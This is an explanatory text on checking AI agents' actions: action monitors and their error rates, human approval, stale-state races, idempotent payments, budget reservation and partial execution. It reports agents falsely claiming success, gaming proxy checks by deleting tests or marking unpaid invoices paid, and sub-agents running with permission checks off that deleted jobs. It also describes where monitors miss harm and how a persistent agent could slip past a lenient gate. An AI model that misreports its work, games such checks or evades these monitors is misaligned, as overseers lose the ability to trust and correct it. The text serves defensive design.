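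The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single word, yes or no, for whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the model rereads the same material, reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model rarely has to do this longer reasoning, which takes more computation.

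*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses both ordinary code and a model to check an agent's actions. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's written policy into program code and yes-or-no questions. When an agent proposes a change, such as cancelling a booking, the code checks facts in the tool records, like dates and amounts. A "decision model", which returns probabilities instead of text, answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less, so the condition counts as met even if the model gives only a 0.2 probability that the customer asked.

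The threshold keeps false alarms down, but the gate is also lenient in another way that matters more for security. After sending back two versions of a proposed change, it lets the third through unchecked so that the agent can't get stuck. The gate therefore helps with reliability, but it wouldn't stop a persistent agent from exceeding a payment limit.

Its effect on reliability was mixed. On a benchmark of telephone support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline bookings, four agents improved by that measure and two got worse. The researchers had switched off one check for the airline tasks because, in trials, it flagged 26% of the times an agent ended its attempt or passed the customer to a person in episodes the agent had otherwise solved. Related systems divide the work differently.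 ShieldAgent derives checkable rules from policy documents, and ToolSafe uses a trained model to assess tool calls and return feedback.

### Comparison with a fixed rule

A program that compares 4,800 with 5,000 gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can repeat the comparison years later. A model's answer can change when the request is reworded or the model is updated. If the model returns a probability, it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. With calibrated probabilities, about one in twenty actions scored at 0.05 would turn out to be acceptable.

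A model is also slower and more expensive to run. Microsoft's policy engine decides nearly every call in under a tenth of a millisecond, whereas a monitor must process a transcript that grows during the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a small increase in cost and in the delay of each tool call. The two-stage design limits this increase because the second stage can reuse nearly all the processing from the first. The decision model in *Think Before You Act* answers all its questions in a single pass, so extra questions add little computation.

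The owner loses nothing by using both a policy engine and a monitor. Her cap of 5,000 belongs in the policy engine, where no model can misjudge it, and the monitor then needs to check only the payments that the engine has allowed.

### Measured error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on real tool calls by its own staff, on 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

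| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed.

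In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The owner's vague message about Northgate could lead a classifier to make the same error.

An outside test produced a much worse figure. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 128 routine maintenance scenarios, such as cancelling a job or deleting old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already allowed them. The classifier missed 64 of the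 91 harmful actions it did judge. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and careful judges may disagree about whether a vague request covers a particular deletion.

Results on deliberate attacks are better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. By contrast, a model that judged tool calls in the ActPlane tests left 70 of 114 violations unresolved. Miss rates for auto mode alone range from 5.7% to 81%, so the rate depends as much on the test cases as on the monitor. An owner who wants to know the miss rate for her own agent needs test cases from her own work, including requests as loose as the ones she writes.

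### Rare harm and frequent alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A million actions then divide like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

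If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of those the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here, 90 of about 5,090 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to about 15%. That is why designers accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, as Anthropic did with its second stage.

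False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a task has 200 harmless actions and each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At Anthropic's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 actions is still 55%. Both calculations assume that false alarms are independent. They probably cluster, because the steps of one job resemble each other. Fewer tasks would then be interrupted, but some would be interrupted several times. The software company Gusto reports that the classifier blocks an action in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions. Many of those sessions will have had far fewer than 200 actions that the classifier had to judge.

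The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. If every alarm ended the task, an agent with these error rates could rarely finish a long job. Auto mode instead refuses the action and gives a reason, and the agent looks for another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

After finding that Claude models had reached outside systems during security tests, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents the company already knew of, about one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, and no others as serious. No team of people could have reviewed that many transcripts, so the result depends on Claude's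 judgement.

### Reading the logs afterwards

That search took place long after the events. A monitor that works on logs doesn't delay the agent, and it can use a stronger model and a longer record, but it can't stop an action. If a payment of 4,800 leaves the bank on Monday and the monitor flags it on Tuesday, the owner can only try to recover the money and prevent another such payment. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

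The company runs such monitors over its own staff's use of agents. According to the report, one monitor that reads both the agent's input and its output flags about 1% of exchanges. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, leaving about 500 for every million exchanges. Software summarises the remainder, and researchers read roughly 50 of the agents' runs a week. As a test, staff planted five records of staged misbehaviour in one day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them.

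The kinds of incident the second stage is meant to catch matter as much as its accuracy. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second dropped them, probably because its designers had tuned it for more serious threats. The company would still have wanted to know about them.

These monitors read only some of the traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report, one monitor reads a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Sampling works better than the 25% figure suggests, because each sample also contains what came before it. If nine more calls follow a harmful one in the same run, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten when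 it samples one call in four, and a 2% chance when it samples 0.2% of them.

Some employees' AI use is not logged. The same post describes how one such employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

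Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

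Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their judgement on the monitoring still deserves weight because they had read evidence that other outsiders hadn't.

### What approval by a person involves

The owner could decide doubtful cases herself. Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval is a step called for by a policy, which must still specify when to ask, what the reviewer sees and what a "yes" permits. A reviewer judges one proposed action, so carefully reviewing the next payment won't reveal whether the agent has already emailed the bank records to a stranger.

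A request that shows only "Pay Northgate 4,800?" gives the owner little information to judge by. She needs the matching order, the entry in the delivery book, earlier payments on the same invoice, and a warning if the account has changed. Ordinary software should assemble this from the tool call and the firm's records, because an agent that treats a forged invoice as genuine will also describe it as genuine. Errico cites research in which attackers made the screen show a different action from the one that ran. The harness should therefore tie each approval to the exact call the owner saw, and request approval again if the payee or the amount changes.

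Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, by Anthropic's count. An earlier count gave 93%. A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because if only one command in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

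The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers were working in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them. An owner approving payments from her own account has more reason to check carefully. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low motivation, although testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach fifty requests.

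Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks disabled. About 43% of users had created standing permissions for tools such as Python, which can run nearly any command.

### Asking less often

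The remedy is to ask the reviewer only about requests that need their attention. In auto mode, the classifier decides first. Progent asks only about changes that would widen the agent's permissions. With the deferral that Errico proposes, an invoice could wait for information from the delivery book instead of the owner's approval.

A fixed rule can also choose which cases a person reviews. If the firm makes 60 payments a week and two go to new or changed accounts, the owner could review those two and leave the rest to the policy engine. She would then have time to call each supplier on a number she already has. But a bill for undelivered boxes would pass without her seeing it if the supplier's account hadn't changed, so the rule has to reflect which losses she fears most.

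Another option is to ask people to approve larger units of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it offers, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how much danger they notice, because they may reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach. The invoice agent could put the day's payments in one list for the owner to approve each afternoon. Most invoices can wait a few hours, but the agent would need to be able to pause without leaving a payment half recorded.

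Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when a change has serious consequences. Its own figures suggest that such review works only if the reviewer gets few requests and has time to read them.

### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which Kaptein and colleagues describe as those that make or support consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that only pays a firm's suppliers probably isn't. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

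The Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A firm whose reviewers approve hundreds of requests a day would struggle to argue that an approval button alone meets that standard.

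## Checking what an action changed

When the owner approves a request to pay Northgate 4,800, she wants Northgate to be paid once, for boxes that arrived. A policy engine, monitor or person reviewing the request can only predict whether that will happen. Afterwards, someone has to check what the action changed in the bank account, the ledger and the supplier's books, which may not agree.

### Predicting an effect before it happens

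Kaptein and colleagues give their policy function the proposed action and its arguments but not its output, which doesn't exist yet. Any check at that point relies on a prediction, the simplest kind being a preview. Before the agent pays Northgate, for example, the bank might show that the payment will leave 2,300 in the account. That figure will be wrong if something else changes the balance first, such as a rent payment.

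More elaborate simulations have the same limit. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, includes a tool called SimAct. The agent proposes up to four plans. SimAct simulates each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city, then recommends the cheapest plan that works. The copy contains typical traffic and the incidents the agent already knows about, so it doesn't include accidents that happen later. The agent must run SimAct before it sets off and after any departure from the plan. This requirement may be necessary, because *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents make poor use of a simulator when they can choose whether to consult it.

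Another approach is to carry out the action in a place where it does no harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents CAPER, which runs a coding agent's shell command in a sandbox, reports the effects to a model that approves or rejects them, and restores the sandbox if the model rejects them. The approver can then judge the command by its effects instead of its text. But the report covers only one run. A script that depends on the date may act differently tomorrow, and an attacker can write one that detects the sandbox and does no harm there. Restoring the sandbox also doesn't undo effects outside it. If the command emails a supplier, the email has gone before the approver reads the report. CAPER therefore suits commands that change local files, but it can't test a payment without moving real money.

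### What no program can decide about a script

Suppose the invoice agent writes a 200-line script to sort the month's invoices and pay those that are due. The owner wants to know whether the script will ever pay an account outside the supplier register, but no checker can determine this correctly for every script. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a property that concerns what they do, rather than how they are written, and others don't, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit.

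The proof for payments is short. Take any program Q that makes no payments, and put it in this script:

```
run Q
pay_supplier(account=stranger, amount=1)
```

The script pays the stranger if and only if Q finishes. A checker that was right about every script could therefore determine whether any given Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so no such checker can exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies this kind of argument to software that approves agents' programs and credits the construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

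The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker may answer "don't know" for some scripts, and the harness can refuse to run them. Many scripts are easy to judge, such as one without loops that calls the bank tool twice with fixed accounts. The owner could also make the agent use a restricted language, as Cedar's designers did for policies. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* notes that exact answers are possible for some restricted designs with inputs of fixed length.

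The theorem also applies only to prediction. If every payment the script attempts goes through the gateway, the gateway can check each account against the register without anyone knowing beforehand what the script will do. The refund limit is a safety property, so a running total can enforce it even though no program can predict every violation. A refusal can still leave a script partly finished, with six of ten invoices paid.

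### Changes between the check and the action

A correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in agents that operate websites. Such an agent captures the page, its model takes a few seconds to choose an action, and the agent then clicks on the live page. By then an advertisement may have covered the button, a price may have changed, or a one-time code may have expired. If the invoice agent reads 4,800 on a supplier's payment page and the price rises to 5,300 before it clicks "Pay", the payment exceeds the owner's cap.

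Jiang and colleagues found that the problem was widespread among ten open-source agents. Their software records changes to the page while the agent plans, then checks that record just before the agent clicks. If a change could affect the action, the software cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

Agents that call tools have the same problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, labelled 66 AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that 56 involve reading something and later acting as if it hadn't changed. Joining pairs of tool calls into single tools, so that the model didn't run between the two steps, cut the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. With rewritten prompts and an automatic detector as well, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three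 tasks. The detector caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences because it relied on the tools' descriptions alone. The experiments used GPT-4o, and a faster model would leave a shorter gap.

To close the gap completely, the system that makes the change must repeat the check in the same step. Databases often do this with version numbers. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of Northgate's entry in the register, and a colleague then corrects the address, which creates version 8. The agent's update request includes the condition that the entry is still at version 7, so the register refuses it and the agent has to read the entry again.

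Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested version checks on tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. In some of the phone-company tasks, Heng changed a fact after the agent had read it. Agents acted on the old fact in all ten episodes with ordinary policy checks, because each call was allowed when they made it, but never did so with version checks. The method depends on recording everything that influenced a decision, which is difficult with a language model. For example, a price quote that the agent read five steps ago may have influenced the order it is placing now.

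Payments are more complicated because the firm keeps the register and the bank makes the transfer, so no single step covers both. The harness can instead lock Northgate's entry in the register until it has sent the payment request. A colleague who wants to correct the account number then has to wait a few seconds.

### When an agent reports success

An agent's own account of what it did is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, in which agents built on eight families of models dealt with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark determines success from the state of its simulated world, whatever the agent says. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those, or about one in 16 of all runs, the final message claimed success. In a typical case,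 the agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred, without checking, that an action must have worked. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and the labels matched a person's judgement in 91.5% of a sample of 200. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. That figure covers older models, including GPT-4o, and only runs in which the agent explicitly stated whether it had succeeded.

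False claims made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may have discouraged false claims, though Advani warns that one such setting, with 15 false claims, can't prove this. Suppliers provide only a partial check on the invoice agent, because they will complain about a missing payment but may not report a duplicate one.

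Asking another model to judge a run from its transcript didn't help much. Advani scored each judge by how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. None of five models from 2024 and 2025 exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier trained on patterns of words scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

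Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop. The classifier can help the owner choose which runs to investigate, but the investigation has to check the affected system directly. For a payment, the owner or her software should look at the bank's list of transactions.

### A payment that times out

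The agent asks the bank to pay Northgate 4,800, and ten seconds later it has received no reply. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have refused it, or the bank may have made the payment but its confirmation was lost. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, or leave Northgate unpaid if it gives up.

Better reasoning can't resolve this, because the agent lacks the deciding fact. Heng tested this by giving a model 40 logs of changes to a shared setting and asking which version was in force. The model was right every time when it could see the last event in the log, but in only 12 to 17 of 40 cases when that event was hidden, close to the one in three expected from guessing. More reasoning, a second agent as reviewer and a vote over five attempts made no significant difference. With a tool that could look up the hidden event, the model got all 40 right again. In a companion study,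 Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed in 76 of 80 cases that the hidden event had changed nothing. An agent that assumes a payment didn't go through because the reply was lost will pay again.

The established remedy is a unique request number, which engineers call an idempotency key:

1. Before sending anything, the harness creates a number for this payment, such as NG-1042-1, and stores it with the payee and amount.
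2. It sends the payment request with the number attached. No reply comes.
3. It asks the bank for the status of NG-1042-1.
4. If the bank has paid, the harness records the payment. If the bank has refused, the harness reports the reason. If the payment is pending, the harness waits and asks again.
5. If the bank has no record of the number, the harness sends the same request again with the same number.

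The last step is safe even if the first request was just slow, because a bank that supports request numbers makes at most one payment for each number and answers a repeat with the original result. If the bank doesn't support them, the harness can only search for a payment with the right reference, and a slow first request might still arrive after the second.

The number must identify one payment and stay the same for every attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period in which the request falls. With that formula, a retry just after the period ends would get a new number, and the bank would treat it as a new payment. Two separate requests with identical contents in one period would share a number,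 and the bank would ignore the second. Storing one number for each intended payment avoids both mistakes.

### Postconditions and state comparison

Asking the bank about NG-1042-1 tests a postcondition, a condition that should hold if an action has succeeded. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. The precondition must hold before the agent may call the tool, and the postcondition determines whether the result enters the system's record of the current state.

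A postcondition has to cover everything the action should have achieved. For a task that enters an invoice in a table, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use

C(S′) = (the row exists) ∧ (its invoice number is the requested one) ∧ (its amount is the requested one)

where S′ is the state after the action. A test for the row alone would accept a half-written entry with no amount. Their checker returns true, false or unknown, because some databases take a while to show a recent change. The software tries again only if the answer is false.

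They tested this in a simulator that made calls time out, hid recent changes, completed only part of an action or introduced conflicting edits. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the tool had received it. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent performed the same action twice. Each figure is based on 25 runs.

| Fault level | Welcome message, retry at once | Welcome message, check first | Invoice entry, retry at once | Invoice entry, check first |
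|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The researchers call all six reductions significant, but by their own figures two, for the welcome message at low and medium fault levels, narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also favours the method, since the prompt for the first group told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out request numbers. Some duplicates remained even with checking. These must come from repeats with a new number or from tools that didn't use the numbers, since a tool that used them would have carried out each request once.

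In a separate run, agents that checked but never retried did about as well as those that checked and then retried, so knowing what had happened mattered more than the second attempt. The published procedure returns "failure" if the checks run out while the outcome is still unknown, which is dangerous for payments. An owner who reads "failure" might pay Northgate by hand, so the software should report "unknown" instead.

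A postcondition can confirm the intended change but may miss an additional one. For example, the agent might enter the invoice correctly but also overwrite Northgate's address. Comparing the whole state before and after the call would reveal this. *StateForge* (2026) uses this comparison to test simulated tools for training agents. It checks that a tool that only reads changes nothing and that a tool that writes changes only what its description permits. This works well in a simulation where nothing else changes the state. In a firm's live database, a colleague may edit the address in the same second, and that edit would look like the agent's unless the database also records who made each change.

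### Two payments under one daily limit

The owner's daily limit (c) needs the affected system to be checked at exactly the right moment. Suppose the firm has spent 8,500 of its 10,000, and two agents each want to pay 1,000:

| Step | What happens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A's check reads 8,500, and 9,500 would be within the limit | 8,500 |
| 2 | Agent B's check also reads 8,500 and passes | 8,500 |
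| 3 | Agent A pays 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 4 | Agent B pays 1,000 | 10,500 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, yet the firm has exceeded its limit by 500. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money before either agent pays. It checks the limit and sets the sum aside in one indivisible step:

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Agent A reserves 1,000 | 8,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
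| Agent B asks for 1,000 and gets a refusal | 8,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| The bank confirms A's payment | 9,500 | 0 | 500 |

If the bank had refused A's payment, the system would have released the 1,000, and B could have tried again. This is less wasteful than Shivakumar and colleagues' rule that a failed call uses up its allowance. If A's payment had timed out, though, the system would have had to keep the money reserved until a query showed whether the payment had gone through.

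Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that this method keeps a budget B safe however many agents share it. At every moment

spent + reserved ≤ B

Only a new reservation can increase the left side, and the system refuses any that would take it above B. A confirmed payment moves money from one term to the other, and a released reservation lowers the sum. The proof assumes that the system counts each payment once, which the request numbers ensure, and that the shared record is available. If it isn't, the system must refuse. Wei and Xiong also point out that an agent given a new budget B for each of n tasks could spend nB in total. Their paper presents a model, with no measurements from a working installation.

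The bank must also charge no more than the system reserved. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers services that may charge more than the requested sum by a known margin. If the bank can add a fee of up to 20 to a foreign payment of 1,000, the system must reserve 1,020.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reported incidents in which agents overspent on calls to language models. They show that the problem recurs across many projects, but not how common it is. Khan also reproduced the race by having several sub-agents check a shared budget before spending from it. The sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials, while three versions with proper locking or reservations never did. Reserving ties up more money than needed for model calls, because nobody knows the price of a call until it ends. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average. An invoice states its amount,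 so the owner can reserve only what she is about to pay.

Showing agents the running total is a poor substitute for enforcing the limit. Heng gave teams of agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. Teams that couldn't see the count used between 57 and 72, with a median of 70. When teams could see it, the median fell to 29, but four of five still went over the limit. When the harness refused the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20, with no loss of progress on the task. Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents also prevented any overrun. Quotas require no shared record, but they can block a payment that the daily limit allows. If the owner split the remaining 1,500 equally between two agents, each would have 750, and neither could make a payment of 1,000.

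### Effects that appear late or in someone else's records

The daily limit depends on figures that the firm and its bank hold, but the owner's limit (e) depends on events that may happen later and elsewhere, because it requires that each supplier is paid once, for goods received.

Suppose the bank confirms the payment to Northgate on Monday, then returns the money on Wednesday because Northgate has closed that account. An agent that checked the postcondition only on Monday will treat the task as finished. Heng staged a similar failure by quietly undoing changes that agents had made in the phone-company tasks. With checks only at the time of each call, agents scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When the harness kept checking and notified the agent that a change no longer held, the agent made the change again and scored 1 in all 15 episodes. The owner's software could query the bank after an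 hour, the next day and a week later. If the firm pays before delivery, the software also has to keep a list of goods that haven't arrived, because no check at the time of payment can show whether they will arrive.

Other organisations hold some of the evidence. The firm's bank can confirm that 4,800 left the account, but only Northgate's ledger shows whether Northgate applied the money to the right invoice. The owner can ask Northgate for a monthly statement and compare it with her own records. But a supplier has an interest in what its statement shows, and one that was paid twice might leave out a payment. Even the firm's own delivery book may record only that a pallet arrived, not that it held 400 boxes instead of 500.

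It can also be hard to tell which action caused a change. If Northgate's statement shows that the debt of 4,800 is gone, the agent may have paid it, the owner may have paid it by telephone, or Northgate may have given a credit for damaged boxes. If the payment reference includes the request number, the firm can match the agent's tool call to a line on the statement. This helps less when several actions together cause the outcome, such as when Northgate stops letting the firm buy on credit after three late payments and a quarrel over damaged boxes.

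### The missing answer key

Researchers can score agents on benchmarks such as AgentDojo and tau-bench because they built the simulated world and know how it should look at the end. In tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, a program compares the final state with the one the task specifies and awards 1 or 0. The owner of the invoice agent has no such specification. To specify exactly how Friday's accounts should look, somebody would have to do the agent's job of reading the invoices, matching them with the deliveries and deciding what to pay.

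An agent can reach the correct final state without following the correct procedure. For example, an invoice agent that pays without checking the delivery book will still produce the right final state if the goods have arrived. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. In Heng's experiment, tau2-bench's scoring didn't penalise agents that acted on outdated figures.

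The owner can still check parts of the answer. Every payment on the bank statement should match exactly one invoice, each invoice should have at most one payment, and each paid invoice should have a delivery. Ordinary software can test these conditions against records the agent can't edit. These checks can expose errors but can't prove there are none, since a forged invoice with a forged delivery note would pass all three.

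She could also work through a sample of invoices herself. That would show whether the agent handled each of those invoices correctly, but small samples often miss rare errors. If the agent mishandles 2% of invoices, a random sample of ten will contain no errors about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A sample of 100 would miss the problem only about 13% of the time, but checking that many would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

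### Checks that stand in for the goal

Without an answer key, people usually check something easier to measure than the goal. For example, ActPlane's rule about tests lets an agent commit code once the test command "exits 0", meaning it ended without reporting an error. This shows only that the tests that ran didn't fail, and those tests may not cover the faulty part of the program. An agent could also delete a failing test, or write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and wrong answers for others.

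The invoice agent could do something similar if its task counts as complete when every invoice due has the status "paid". If the agent can edit that field, it can mark the invoices as paid without sending any money. It needn't intend to deceive anyone, since this result satisfies the instruction to clear the list. If a payment requires an entry in the delivery book and the agent can write in the book, it can also add the missing entry itself.

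A check can also measure the wrong thing even when the agent does not misbehave. In an early version of Heng's experiment with the command limit, the guard counted entries in an internal ledger instead of commands. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20, and the guard made no difference. Heng found the mistake only after scoring the runs.

Some of these checks reject good work. On the benchmark Heng used, teams of agents passed 35.4% of tasks, compared with 15.9% for single agents with the same information. Many of the single agents had done the work but hadn't written the file in which a reviewer approves it. When Heng counted such runs as passes, teams passed 36.0% and single agents 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

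The best available remedy is to measure as close to the goal as possible, using records the agent can't change. For code, that means running tests the agent can neither see nor edit, in addition to the ones it works with. For invoices, the "paid" status should come from the bank's record, and the person who unloads the van should make the entry in the delivery book.

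## Blocking, pausing and undoing actions

Suppose the firm has already spent 8,500 today when the agent proposes to pay Northgate 4,800. The policy engine detects that this would break the daily limit of 10,000. The harness can refuse the call or respond in other ways, and each response leaves the firm's affairs in a different state.

### Responses to a failed check

| Response | State it leaves behind |
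|---|---|
| Refuse the call | The invoice stays unpaid, and the agent keeps working |
| Refuse and explain | The same, but the agent can correct its proposal |
| Alter the call, for instance by paying only the 1,500 still available | Northgate has part of its money |
| Hold the call for review | The invoice stays unpaid until someone decides |
| End the task | Earlier steps keep their effects, and later ones never happen |
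| Withdraw the agent's credentials | The same, and the agent can't correct what it has done |
| Reverse earlier steps | It depends on the step: a deleted draft leaves nothing, but a refund leaves two lines on the bank statement |

Refusing an action changes nothing outside the agent, but the agent still has a task to finish. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push an agent onto paths nobody anticipated. The ActPlane tests showed that explaining the refusal reduces this risk. In *Think Before You Act*, the harness discards the refused proposal and keeps the reason in the conversation for only one attempt, so that old criticisms don't pile up. After a second refusal, it tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again.

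Altering a call works best when it removes something harmful, such as a bank statement attached to an email. If the harness cuts a payment from 4,800 to 1,500 without telling the agent, the agent will record 4,800 as paid. The harness needs to check a held call again before releasing it, since the balance or the supplier's details may have changed.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials may not stop a request it has already sent. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. If a bank checks only on acceptance and has accepted a payment at 10:00, cancelling the agent's token at 10:01 will not stop the payment.

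### The harm in stopping halfway

Suppose the policy engine lets the agent mark Northgate's invoice as paid, then refuses its request to pay through the bank tool. Both decisions follow the rules, but the ledger is now wrong. Tomorrow's run will skip the invoice, and the owner may learn of the mistake only when Northgate complains. Paying first is no safer, because if the task ends before the agent updates the ledger, the next run may pay again.

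The "pending" entry that makes the ledger rule enforceable also identifies an interrupted payment, so software can check its status with the bank. The harness can also check the whole sequence before the first step and reserve the 4,800 before the agent writes to the ledger. This prevents predictable refusals, but the bank may still reject the payment.

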